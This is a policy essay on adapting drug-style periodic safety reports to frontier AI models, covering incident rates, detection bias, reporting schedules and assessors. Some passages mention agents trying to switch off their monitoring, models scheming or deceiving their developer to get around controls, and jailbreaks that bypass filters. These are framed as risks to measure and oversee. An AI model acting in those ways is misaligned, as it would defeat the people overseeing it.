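*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report and who should receive it. Governments would learn how people use each model and what the developer is training next. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would all receive risk assessments, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards, including any that failed. The paper leaves open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk.

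In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) deliberately choose reports triggered by events. They contrast these with the quarterly reports that American companies file with their financial regulator, in which a company assesses its own risks and has more discretion over what to say. Under their proposal, developers would at first have to report only a narrow list of severe events, while users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues for such a system. Event reports would feed into a periodic report, as individual case reports do for drugs. They can't replace it because, as Gailmard and her co-authors concede, they don't show how large a risk is unless someone also knows how much people use the model.

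The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) uses interviews with 20 experts to examine how well FDA's oversight, particularly of high-risk medical devices, would suit AI. The institute, a British research body, wants regulators to approve the most capable models before release. After release, companies would disclose incidents and near misses, an ombudsman would take complaints, and regulators could investigate. None of the paper's seven recommendations for the period after release calls for scheduled reports, although it describes a review of safety and efficacy data every six to twelve months as part of FDA's practice.

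Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list figures that governments could request from AI companies in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They suggest that companies could send some of these figures regularly, as British payment firms do for the national statistics office. That would set a schedule for sending the data but not for evaluating it. Stein and Dunlop's earlier essay, *Safe beyond sale* (2024), includes a mock-up of a report with examples of what it might contain.

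A safety case would supply the report's argument that the model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "living safety case", which the developer updates when it retrains the model or connects it to new tools, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each periodic report could still start from the current version.

### The drug report, part by part

The main parts of a PBRER have fairly natural counterparts for an AI model, but the data for some of them hardly exist.

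| Part of the drug report | Counterpart for an AI model | Do the data exist? | Who holds them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference safety information** | The system card or safety case in force when the interval began | Yes, though often only as of release | Developer; much is public |
| **Actions taken for safety reasons** | Log of restrictions, withdrawn features and orders from authorities | Yes | Developer and authorities |
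| **Exposure** | Conversations, users and agent tasks, by version and type of use | Yes for models that companies host; in part for open-weight models | Hosts and application providers |
| **Case tabulations** | Confirmed incidents and near misses, for the interval and in total | In part, without a common definition | Developers, application providers, users and public databases |
| **Signal log** | Open concerns, with dates, evidence and status | Probably, but scattered through internal records | Developer |
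| **Risk minimisation** | Safeguards, with coverage and test results | In part | Developer and outside testers |
| **Evaluation of benefit** | Measured results for each main use | Very little | Researchers, customers and developers |

A system card can serve as reference safety information only if the developer freezes one version for comparison, so that readers can tell which findings are new. A safety case would serve better because it links each claim to its evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that these links make it easier to see how a change, such as a safeguard no longer working, affects the whole argument.

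To measure exposure, Stein and his co-authors suggest reporting total use of the model, broken down by industry, region and purpose, such as therapy or screening job applicants. They would also include how far applications let the model use tools such as a web browser. Developers can already produce some of this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Anthropic's Clio, a system that groups chat transcripts by similarity and has Claude label the groups. Clio is meant to find uses that nobody thought to look for, and PBRERs cover unapproved uses of a drug for the same reason.

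Exposure should include the developer's own use of the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests asking developers, for instance, what proportion of changes to their training process are reviewed by a human expert. It recommends a general report for the public and a more detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators. The same division would suit the rest of a drug-style report, since exact usage figures could help competitors and a full account of a failed safeguard could help attackers.

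Incidents are harder to tabulate than drug reactions because there is no agreement on what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the existing definitions. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has happened. California's also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether a fault that recurs in a thousand conversations should count as one incident or a thousand.

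A developer could define the incident rates in its report by stating a precise question in advance. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such questions: among a given group with a given exposure, how many events of a given kind occur in a given period? This form fixes both the numerator and the denominator, so readers would notice if the developer changed either one in its next report.

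The log of open concerns would be the newest part for most developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rules for reviewing its own framework at least once a year. The rules' non-exhaustive list of information sources includes research, evaluation results and discussions within the industry, but doesn't mention complaints or incidents from ordinary use. In a drug-style log, one entry might read: "Model agrees with users' delusions in very long conversations. First noticed 3 March, from complaints. Tested on 500 long conversations. Result unclear; larger test due in June." The next report would have to include the results of the larger test.

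The developer should report both whether its safeguards work and whether they were switched on, as EU rules now require for drugs. Anthropic's filters, for example, could have passed a test perfectly while its contractors' conversations bypassed them. Tests also go out of date. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that developers will probably have to revise their safety arguments when someone discovers a clever jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions.

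For most rows of the table, the developer or its customers hold the data, so a regulator would have to rely on them for it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information on how models perform after release. Bommasani and his co-authors assembled a sample report from the best disclosures developers had made by 2023, but they could not fill in 18 of the 100 items because no major developer disclosed them. Several of the 18 concerned usage and impact.

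Kolt and his co-authors warn that a duty to report could also lead developers to test less rigorously, because they would have to disclose the results. They suggest some legal protection for developers that report in good faith.

### An invented example: harmful conversations

Suppose a developer reports on a chatbot every six months. The developer counts a case when a trained reviewer confirms that the chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, or failed to discourage it. All the figures in this example are invented.

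| | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Confirmed harmful cases | 40 | 90 |
| Cases per 100 million conversations | 4 | 3 |

The number of cases has more than doubled, while the rate has fallen by a quarter. More people came to harm, so the developer may need to do more to help them, but there is no sign in the figures that the chatbot itself became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues would call this pattern "mitigating", because more people are exposed and the harm per exposure is falling.

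The second rate is 0.75 times the first, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.52 to 1.09, so chance alone could explain the fall.

A bigger problem, as with drug reactions, is that the developer counts only the cases it finds. If it finds a share $d_1$ of all cases in the first period and $d_2$ in the second, the true rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ are related by

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1}=\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{d_1}{d_2}.$$

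The same 40 and 90 confirmed cases can therefore mean very different things:

| Share of cases the developer finds | True rate, first period | True rate, second period |
|---|---|---|
| All, in both periods | 4 | 3 |
| Rises from a quarter to a half | 16 | 6 |
| Falls from a half to a quarter | 8 | 12 |

If detection improved, the chatbot's true rate fell much more than its published rate. With a slightly larger improvement in detection, the published rate would have risen while the true rate fell, and the developer would have looked worse for searching harder. If detection got worse, perhaps because many users moved to other companies' apps, the true rate rose by 50%. The true rate fell only if $d_2$ is more than three-quarters of $d_1$.

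The report needs an estimate of the problems the developer misses. Bommasani and his co-authors suggest checking a random sample of conversations, as social media companies do with posts to estimate how much hate speech escapes their filters. This works for common problems, but if a problem occurs in 3 of every 100 million conversations, the developer would have to check about 33 million to expect to find one case.

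For rare problems, the developer could estimate the total number of cases by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose that in the second period its automatic monitor found 60 cases and users reported 45, with 15 found both ways, for 90 different cases in total. The monitor caught 15 of the 45 cases that users reported, or a third. If it also caught a third of all cases, there were 180. Suppose that in the first period the monitor found 30 cases and users reported 20, with 10 found both ways. The monitor caught half of the cases that users reported, so by the same reasoning there were 60 in all. The true rate would then be 6 per 100 million in both periods, with no improvement.

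This estimate is probably too low in each period, because an obviously harmful conversation is more likely both to trigger the monitor and to prompt a complaint. But it shows why developers need reports from people as well as from automatic monitors. Sidhu and her co-authors cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. When a developer improves its monitor, it should run the new version on a sample of conversations from the previous period, if its privacy rules allow it to keep them.

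The comparison is also misleading if people start using the model differently. Suppose everyone only chatted in the first period, but the 3 billion conversations in the second included 100 million agent tasks, in which the model sent messages and bought things for the user. The developer now counts any confirmed serious harm. If 30 of the 90 cases came from agent tasks, the rate was 30 per 100 million for agent tasks and about 2 per 100 million for chats. Chat had become safer, and agent tasks were more than 14 times as risky as chat, but readers couldn't see either fact from the overall average of 3. If agent tasks grew to a third of all use and neither rate changed, the average would rise to about 11.

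The reported rate of harm also depends on the unit used to measure use. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task and a chatbot gives five answers per conversation. If a task and a conversation are equally likely to cause harm, the agent will have a lower rate per step. The developer should report each kind of use separately and choose a unit that reflects how the harm occurs. For mistaken payments, that might be the number of payments.

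Mengesha and colleagues ran into similar problems with real data. They searched a public incident database for cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm among US users, or failing to discourage it. They found 2 cases for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because three entries summarised many conversations. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is weak evidence that chatbots became more harmful, since one company's disclosure can change such a count enormously.

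### What counts as one product?

A drug's active substance stays the same from one report to the next, but a chatbot may keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. Today's models generally don't learn from their conversations, because developers fix the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, before release. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers disclose little about how often they update the weights. A developer can also change the model's standing instructions, tools or filters without updating the weights.

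If each version had its own report, the cumulative record would restart with every update, and many versions would be retired before much evidence had accumulated. A single report on all versions could hide differences between them. Suppose the chatbot's 90 cases came from two versions, one with 30 cases in 2 billion conversations and the other with 60 in 1 billion. The second version's rate is four times the first's, but the overall rate is still 3 per 100 million.

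Drug rules call for one report per active substance. An AI developer could reasonably write one report per family of models that share the same basic training, with exposure and cases for each version and a log of other important changes. Regulators would need to define a family so that a developer could not clear its record by renaming a model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends comparing each version with the one before. Each report should also compare the current version with a fixed earlier one, because small increases in risk compound. If a developer accepts every update that adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk, ten updates could raise it by 63 per cent.

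Signs of harm are harder to see when a model is built into another company's service. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service itself, but Duolingo, a language-learning company, has built its own application on OpenAI's GPT-4. Stein and his co-authors explain that in such cases the application provider receives the usage data. The company hosting the model also processes the data, but its customers often expect it not to look at their conversations. It may see that a request came from a health app without learning that the user later fell ill. Sidhu and her co-authors conclude that no single company can see all the signs of harm.

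A joint assessment like the EU's PSUSA could combine evidence from developers and application providers. The developer could report on the model, and large application providers could submit case counts and usage figures in the same format. Smaller providers might only have to pass on serious incidents, and developers could make this a requirement in their contracts. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants application providers to tell people which model they are using. Otherwise, a user who is harmed may not know whose product to report.

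Some companies go further and *fine-tune* a model, training it a little more for a particular purpose. Gailmard and her co-authors note that this can weaken its safety features. Whoever makes a substantial change should report on the result, but the original developer should still compile the harms it knows of from all variants. If the same fault appears in a tutoring app and a legal assistant built on the same model, that model is a likely source.

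### Open-weight models

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. A cloud company that runs such a model for customers still has usage data, but anyone with suitable hardware can also run the model privately. Stein and his co-authors expect that collecting data at scale from many small users will be difficult. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one copy may serve a million people while another is never used.

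The developer could still report partial exposure by obtaining totals from the main cloud companies, adding a survey estimate of private use, and giving a range. An imperfect denominator can still be useful, as it is for drugs, but a very uncertain one can be worse than none. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The report would then describe cases without calculating a rate.

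Even a list of cases requires knowing which model caused each harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses techniques for making a model's output traceable, such as embedding an identifiable pattern in it. These techniques are less dependable for open-weight models, because a malicious user who controls the weights may be able to remove the pattern.

A report on an open-weight model would therefore be weakest on deliberate misuse, and the developer could not recall the copies if it found a serious problem. This makes pre-release evidence more important than it is for a hosted model. The periodic report could still warn people who run the model, help them choose safeguards and inform the decision whether to release the next model the same way.

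### Severe harms too rare to count

Counting cases won't reveal much about the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. If no such disaster occurs in 3 billion conversations, the developer can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per billion conversations. At 6 billion conversations a year, there could still be about six disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but developers keep making models more capable and attackers learn from each other.

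The best substitute is to count near misses, the events that can come before a disaster, such as users getting past a filter on weapons content or agents trying to switch off their monitoring. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and her co-authors find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one disaster, so a rise in their number is a reason to investigate but does not measure the risk.

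For these harms, the report would have to rest on a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses one such case, which argues that a model is unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developer. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers' basic worry is that developers are working to give models many of them. They recommend that reviewers obtain a justified period of validity for the safety case, and that the case describe what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

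A periodic report could then check those predictions. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. Each report could state whether that assumption held and how much margin remained. This is weaker evidence than a rate based on thousands of cases, but it can show the developer that its argument is failing before anyone is hurt.

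### Benefit without approved uses

A PBRER generally covers benefits only for approved uses. AI models have no approved uses, and people use the same model to write software, ask about a rash or talk when they are lonely. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes this as a limit of the FDA's approach, because the agency largely assesses safety and efficacy in narrow contexts.

The institute also says that FDA requires developers of a technology with many possible uses, such as gene editing, to specify the intended ones. An AI developer's report could similarly name the model's main uses, give each one's share of total use, and weigh benefit against harm separately for each. Separate weighing would prevent a developer from setting the time saved by programmers against harm to teenagers who confide in a chatbot. Uses outside the list would count only towards harm, as they do for drugs.

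The hard part would be gathering evidence that the model helps people, because its popularity shows only that they want to use it. Chat logs seldom record what happened to the user afterwards, so for health questions, researchers would have to compare people who asked the model with similar people who used a search engine or called a nurse. Suppose such studies found that for every 100 million health conversations, 20,000 people got necessary treatment sooner and 500 put it off. The benefit would outweigh the harm unless a delay did at least 40 times as much harm as earlier treatment did good.

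Developers could begin with the few uses that are common and carry a risk of serious harm, such as health and emotional support, and say plainly where they have no evidence of benefit. A short description would be enough for most other uses, as it is in most drug reports.

Catastrophic risks don't fit this method. A patient who takes a drug usually bears most of its risks and receives most of its benefits. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have had no part in the conversation and might never have used the model. The developer should therefore assess such risks for the model as a whole and not weigh them against the benefits of any single use.

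## When should an AI report be due, and who should assess it?

AI developers often replace a model sooner than drug regulators would finish assessing a report on it. In the EU drug system, a decision on a new harm can take up to 454 days with six-monthly reports and 1,387 days with three-yearly ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and shut it down on 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date, a community-run list of product lifetimes. If GPT-4 had been on the three-year cycle and someone had noticed a harm on launch day, the decision could have come as late as 30 December 2026, two months after the shutdown.

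### How quickly developers replace models

The six-month cycle is also too slow. The table shows this cycle for three models released in 2025, with the first reporting interval starting on the day of release. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI. They are for access through each developer's API, the service other companies use to build on a model.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
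|---|---|---|---|
| **Released** | 5 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 12 November 2025 |
| **First successor** | November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| **Report due** | 15 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| **Assessors' recommendation** | 13 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| **Binding decision** | 2 November 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 9 February 2027 |
| **API retirement** | 5 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
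| **Newer versions by the recommendation** | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The last row counts Opus models for Anthropic and main numbered versions for OpenAI, leaving out those made only for chat or coding. All three models had a successor before their first six months of data were complete. GPT-5.1 had a successor after 29 days. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was two months before its first data lock point.

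However, people keep using models after their successors are released. GPT-5 will have been available to other companies for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down. Some use may continue even after the developer's retirement date. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it offers, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown.

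If a faster timetable allowed three months for collecting data, 30 days for writing the report and 45 for assessing it, the assessment would be finished at most about 166 days after a harm occurred. It would have arrived before any of the three models left the API, but after each had a successor and after GPT-5.1 had left ChatGPT. Assessing a report in 45 days would also be demanding, since METR took 10 to 12 weeks to comment on parts of Anthropic's August report.

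If a model's successor arrives after a month, no realistic timetable for reporting and assessment can finish first, which is another reason to report on a family of models. The assessor can then ask whether the new model has the old one's fault. Someone may have to test both models to find out, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models when it retires them. But it has committed to preserving the weights, so it could give an assessor access to a stored copy.

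Developers could be required to file a closing report when they retire a model, listing the unresolved concerns and explaining how they will test their newer models for them. They would have time to write it, because Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for a generally available one.

### Four ways to set the date

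| What makes a report due | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed calendar** | Slow changes that nobody has reported | Events just after the cut-off date | Release a risky model just after the cut-off |
| **Release or capability jump** | New dangers, before many people use the model | Harms that develop while the model stays the same | Describe a large upgrade as minor, or split it up |
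| **Volume of use** | Harms among large numbers of users | Dangerous models with few users | Divide use among several product names |
| **Regulator's risk-based list** | Risks the regulator already worries about | Risks it has not thought of | Play down a risk to get a longer interval |

The cut-off problem can arise without bad intent. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Opus 5 available until at least 24 July 2027, which suggests that the model came out on 24 July 2026. The coverage date of the August Risk Report was nine days earlier, so the report could contain no evidence from the model's public use. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the cut-off date itself and requiring developers to add important late information, as drug companies must.

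If every release triggered a report, there could soon be too many to assess. OpenAI released six main versions between 5 March and 17 November 2026, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, or about one every seven weeks. An assessor who received a full report on each would seldom finish one before the next arrived. If only large jumps in capability required a report, the developer would have a reason to call each jump small. The regulator should therefore compare each new model with the one in the last assessed report, so that several small upgrades can together trigger a new one.

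If use triggers reports, they become more frequent as more people are exposed. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot had to report after every 500 million conversations. The chatbot had 1 billion conversations in the first six months and 3 billion in the second, so the developer would have reported every three months at first and then every month, much as vaccine makers did during the pandemic. Each report would have contained about 15 to 20 confirmed harmful cases, enough for a doubling to stand out. But a model used by only a few hundred of the developer's own staff would never reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. FDA's old rule requiring a review after 10,000 users had the same flaw for drugs that treat rare diseases.

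A risk-based list lets the regulator focus on the models it is most worried about, but changes would have to take effect sooner than they do on the EU's list for drugs, where they take six months from publication. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for only four months.

These methods work better together. A sensible rule would require a report on each model family every six months, and sooner if a release or a rise in use passed a set threshold. The regulator could shorten the interval, but the developer could not lengthen it, whereas California's law now lets developers lengthen the interval for summaries on internal use. A developer that split a big upgrade into small ones would still have to report within six months, and one that released a much stronger model the day after the cut-off would have to report early.

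### Should reports become less frequent as a model ages?

Drug reports become less frequent because the drug stays the same and regulators learn more about it, but an AI model can become riskier with age. If a developer lets a two-year-old model make payments, or cuts its price so that schools start using it, the evidence from its first two years is little help in predicting how it will behave in its new role. Attackers also keep finding new ways around safeguards, perhaps after the developer has turned its attention to newer models. Anthropic, for instance, has a "legacy" stage in which a model no longer receives updates.

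Models that only the developer hosts would rarely last long enough to move to three-yearly reports, which begin four years after launch under the EU's standard schedule for drugs. GPT-4 lasted only about three years and seven months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and plans to remove it from the API in January 2027, after two years and eight months.

Continued reporting matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot retire copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and people could still be running it in ten years. Yearly reports might be enough for such a model if its use is low and stable, it has gained no important new tools, and no serious concern is unresolved. A major change in any of these conditions should restore the six-month interval. The regulator should also be able to restore that interval, because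 the developer may not know about every change in how people use an open-weight model.

### Who could assess the reports?

There are three plausible kinds of assessor:

| | Public agency | Reviewer chosen by the developer | Accredited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the accreditation rules and contract guarantee |
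| **Expertise** | Depends on whom it can hire | Can be very high | Probably stronger on records than on dangerous capabilities |
| **Independence** | From the developer, though not from politicians | Weak, because the developer controls future access | Depends on who appoints and pays it |
| **Power to order a change** | Yes, if the law provides it | None | None, but it can refuse to approve |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that a reviewer chosen by the developer can be critical, but nobody could make Anthropic act on the findings. A developer could also choose a reviewer because it expected a lenient review.

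Accreditation could help with that problem if a public body set the standards and could remove auditors who fell short. Few candidates would be available at first because this kind of review is new. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income also has a reason to keep that developer happy. To avoid this, the regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and charge all developers a fee to pay for them. EMA also gets most of its income from company fees, but a drug company cannot take its report to a different agency.

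Only a public agency can order a change. In the EU, the AI Office already has that power, so it is the obvious assessor there. National AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have relevant expertise, but governments set them up to test models in cooperation with developers, not to act as regulators.

An accredited auditor and the agency should probably divide the work. The auditor would check the evidence inside the company, including its incident records and whether its safeguards were switched on. The agency would then read the report and the auditor's findings and decide what had to change. Drug regulators divide the work between inspectors and assessors in a similar way.

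### The White House accord

The United States is about to try voluntary auditing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and xAI appears as SpaceX in the December announcements.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

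- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses whether the controls work.
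- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

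Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor on the last day of December, the board committee could meet a month later with little or no audit evidence to consider.

The announced terms also do not require auditors to review recurring reports such as Anthropic's. The auditor assesses the company's controls and reports to the company's board, and a company could meet these terms without showing the findings to the government or the public. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told companies in October to report incidents, but such reports are made only when an incident occurs.

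Even so, an audit of controls could have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Readers of the February report had no way to discover the gap, but an auditor who asked for a list of every way to access the models, and checked the filters on each, would have had a good chance of finding it.

Anthropic could ask its new auditor to make such checks for its next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February. If it hired the auditor at the hiring deadline, the auditor would have about six weeks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company on automated research alone.

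The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. If Congress did so, it could require auditors to examine the evidence behind each periodic report and send their findings to a regulator.

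### How many assessors would it take?

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff an agency would need. That work took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 staff-weeks, for one section of one report. Anthropic's February report covered four threats. Examining all four at that depth twice a year would take about 220 staff-weeks, or five people who each work 44 weeks a year. The agency would need about 30 assessors for six developers and 60 for twelve.

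These figures leave out managers, lawyers, security staff and the computing power for tests. They may also be too high for routine assessments, since METR made its own estimate of the speed of Anthropic's research instead of checking the company's estimate.

A national regulator could employ 30 people for this work, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers do. The task looks much harder for the state offices that receive developers' reports in California and New York. The AI Office also has to supervise many providers of less advanced models.

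Public bodies could share the work, as European drug regulators do. One national institute could lead the assessment of each developer's report and send its draft assessment to the others for comment. A single institute could realistically assign about five specialists to each developer. However, developers would have to trust several governments with sensitive information, and might reasonably object that every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

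### Would the reports become a formality?

There is a strong case that frequent AI safety reports would become a formality. A developer that must report every six months will reuse most of its text, and an assessor who has read five reassuring reports will probably read the sixth less carefully. Both can then cite the report as proof of oversight. Most drug assessments end with no change, and FDA's scheduled reviews found so little that Congress abolished them. AI reports could do worse, because writing them may take staff away from testing the next model.

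Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring every assessment to end in a decision with reasons. The assessor would either accept the report or order the developer to make a specific change or answer a question by a set date. An assessor who wanted to keep an old concern open would have to explain what new evidence could settle it. Otherwise the list of concerns would keep growing, as it did in drug reports.

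Publishing the assessments would put pressure on both the assessor and the developer, because outsiders could see whether the assessor had asked difficult questions and whether the developer had answered them. Some details would have to stay secret, but METR's review of Anthropic's research shows that an assessor can still publish its main conclusions.

Assessors could also check some sections closely instead of skimming them all. Suppose a report has four main sections and the assessor picks one at random after the developer submits it. Over two years of six-monthly reports, four in all, any given section would have a 68 per cent chance of being examined closely at least once. The developer would have to prepare every section knowing it might be picked. The assessor could still add any section that looked worrying.

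Developers should also be able to drop sections when they have nothing new to report, but this conflicts with a useful drug rule that requires companies to say when they have no news on a subject. An AI developer could at first follow that rule with one sentence giving the date and method of its check. After two reports with nothing new in a section, it could ask the regulator to let it omit that section. The section would return automatically if the model gained new tools or a new group of users.

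The law that requires the reports could include an expiry date. After three years, the regulator would publish how many assessments had led to a change in a model or its safeguards, and how many of those changes were not already under way through a faster channel. It would also publish how many suspected risks the reports had confirmed or ruled out, and how much staff time developers and assessors had used. The requirement would then lapse unless the legislature voted to keep it. Developers and the regulator would know from the start what evidence the legislature would consider.
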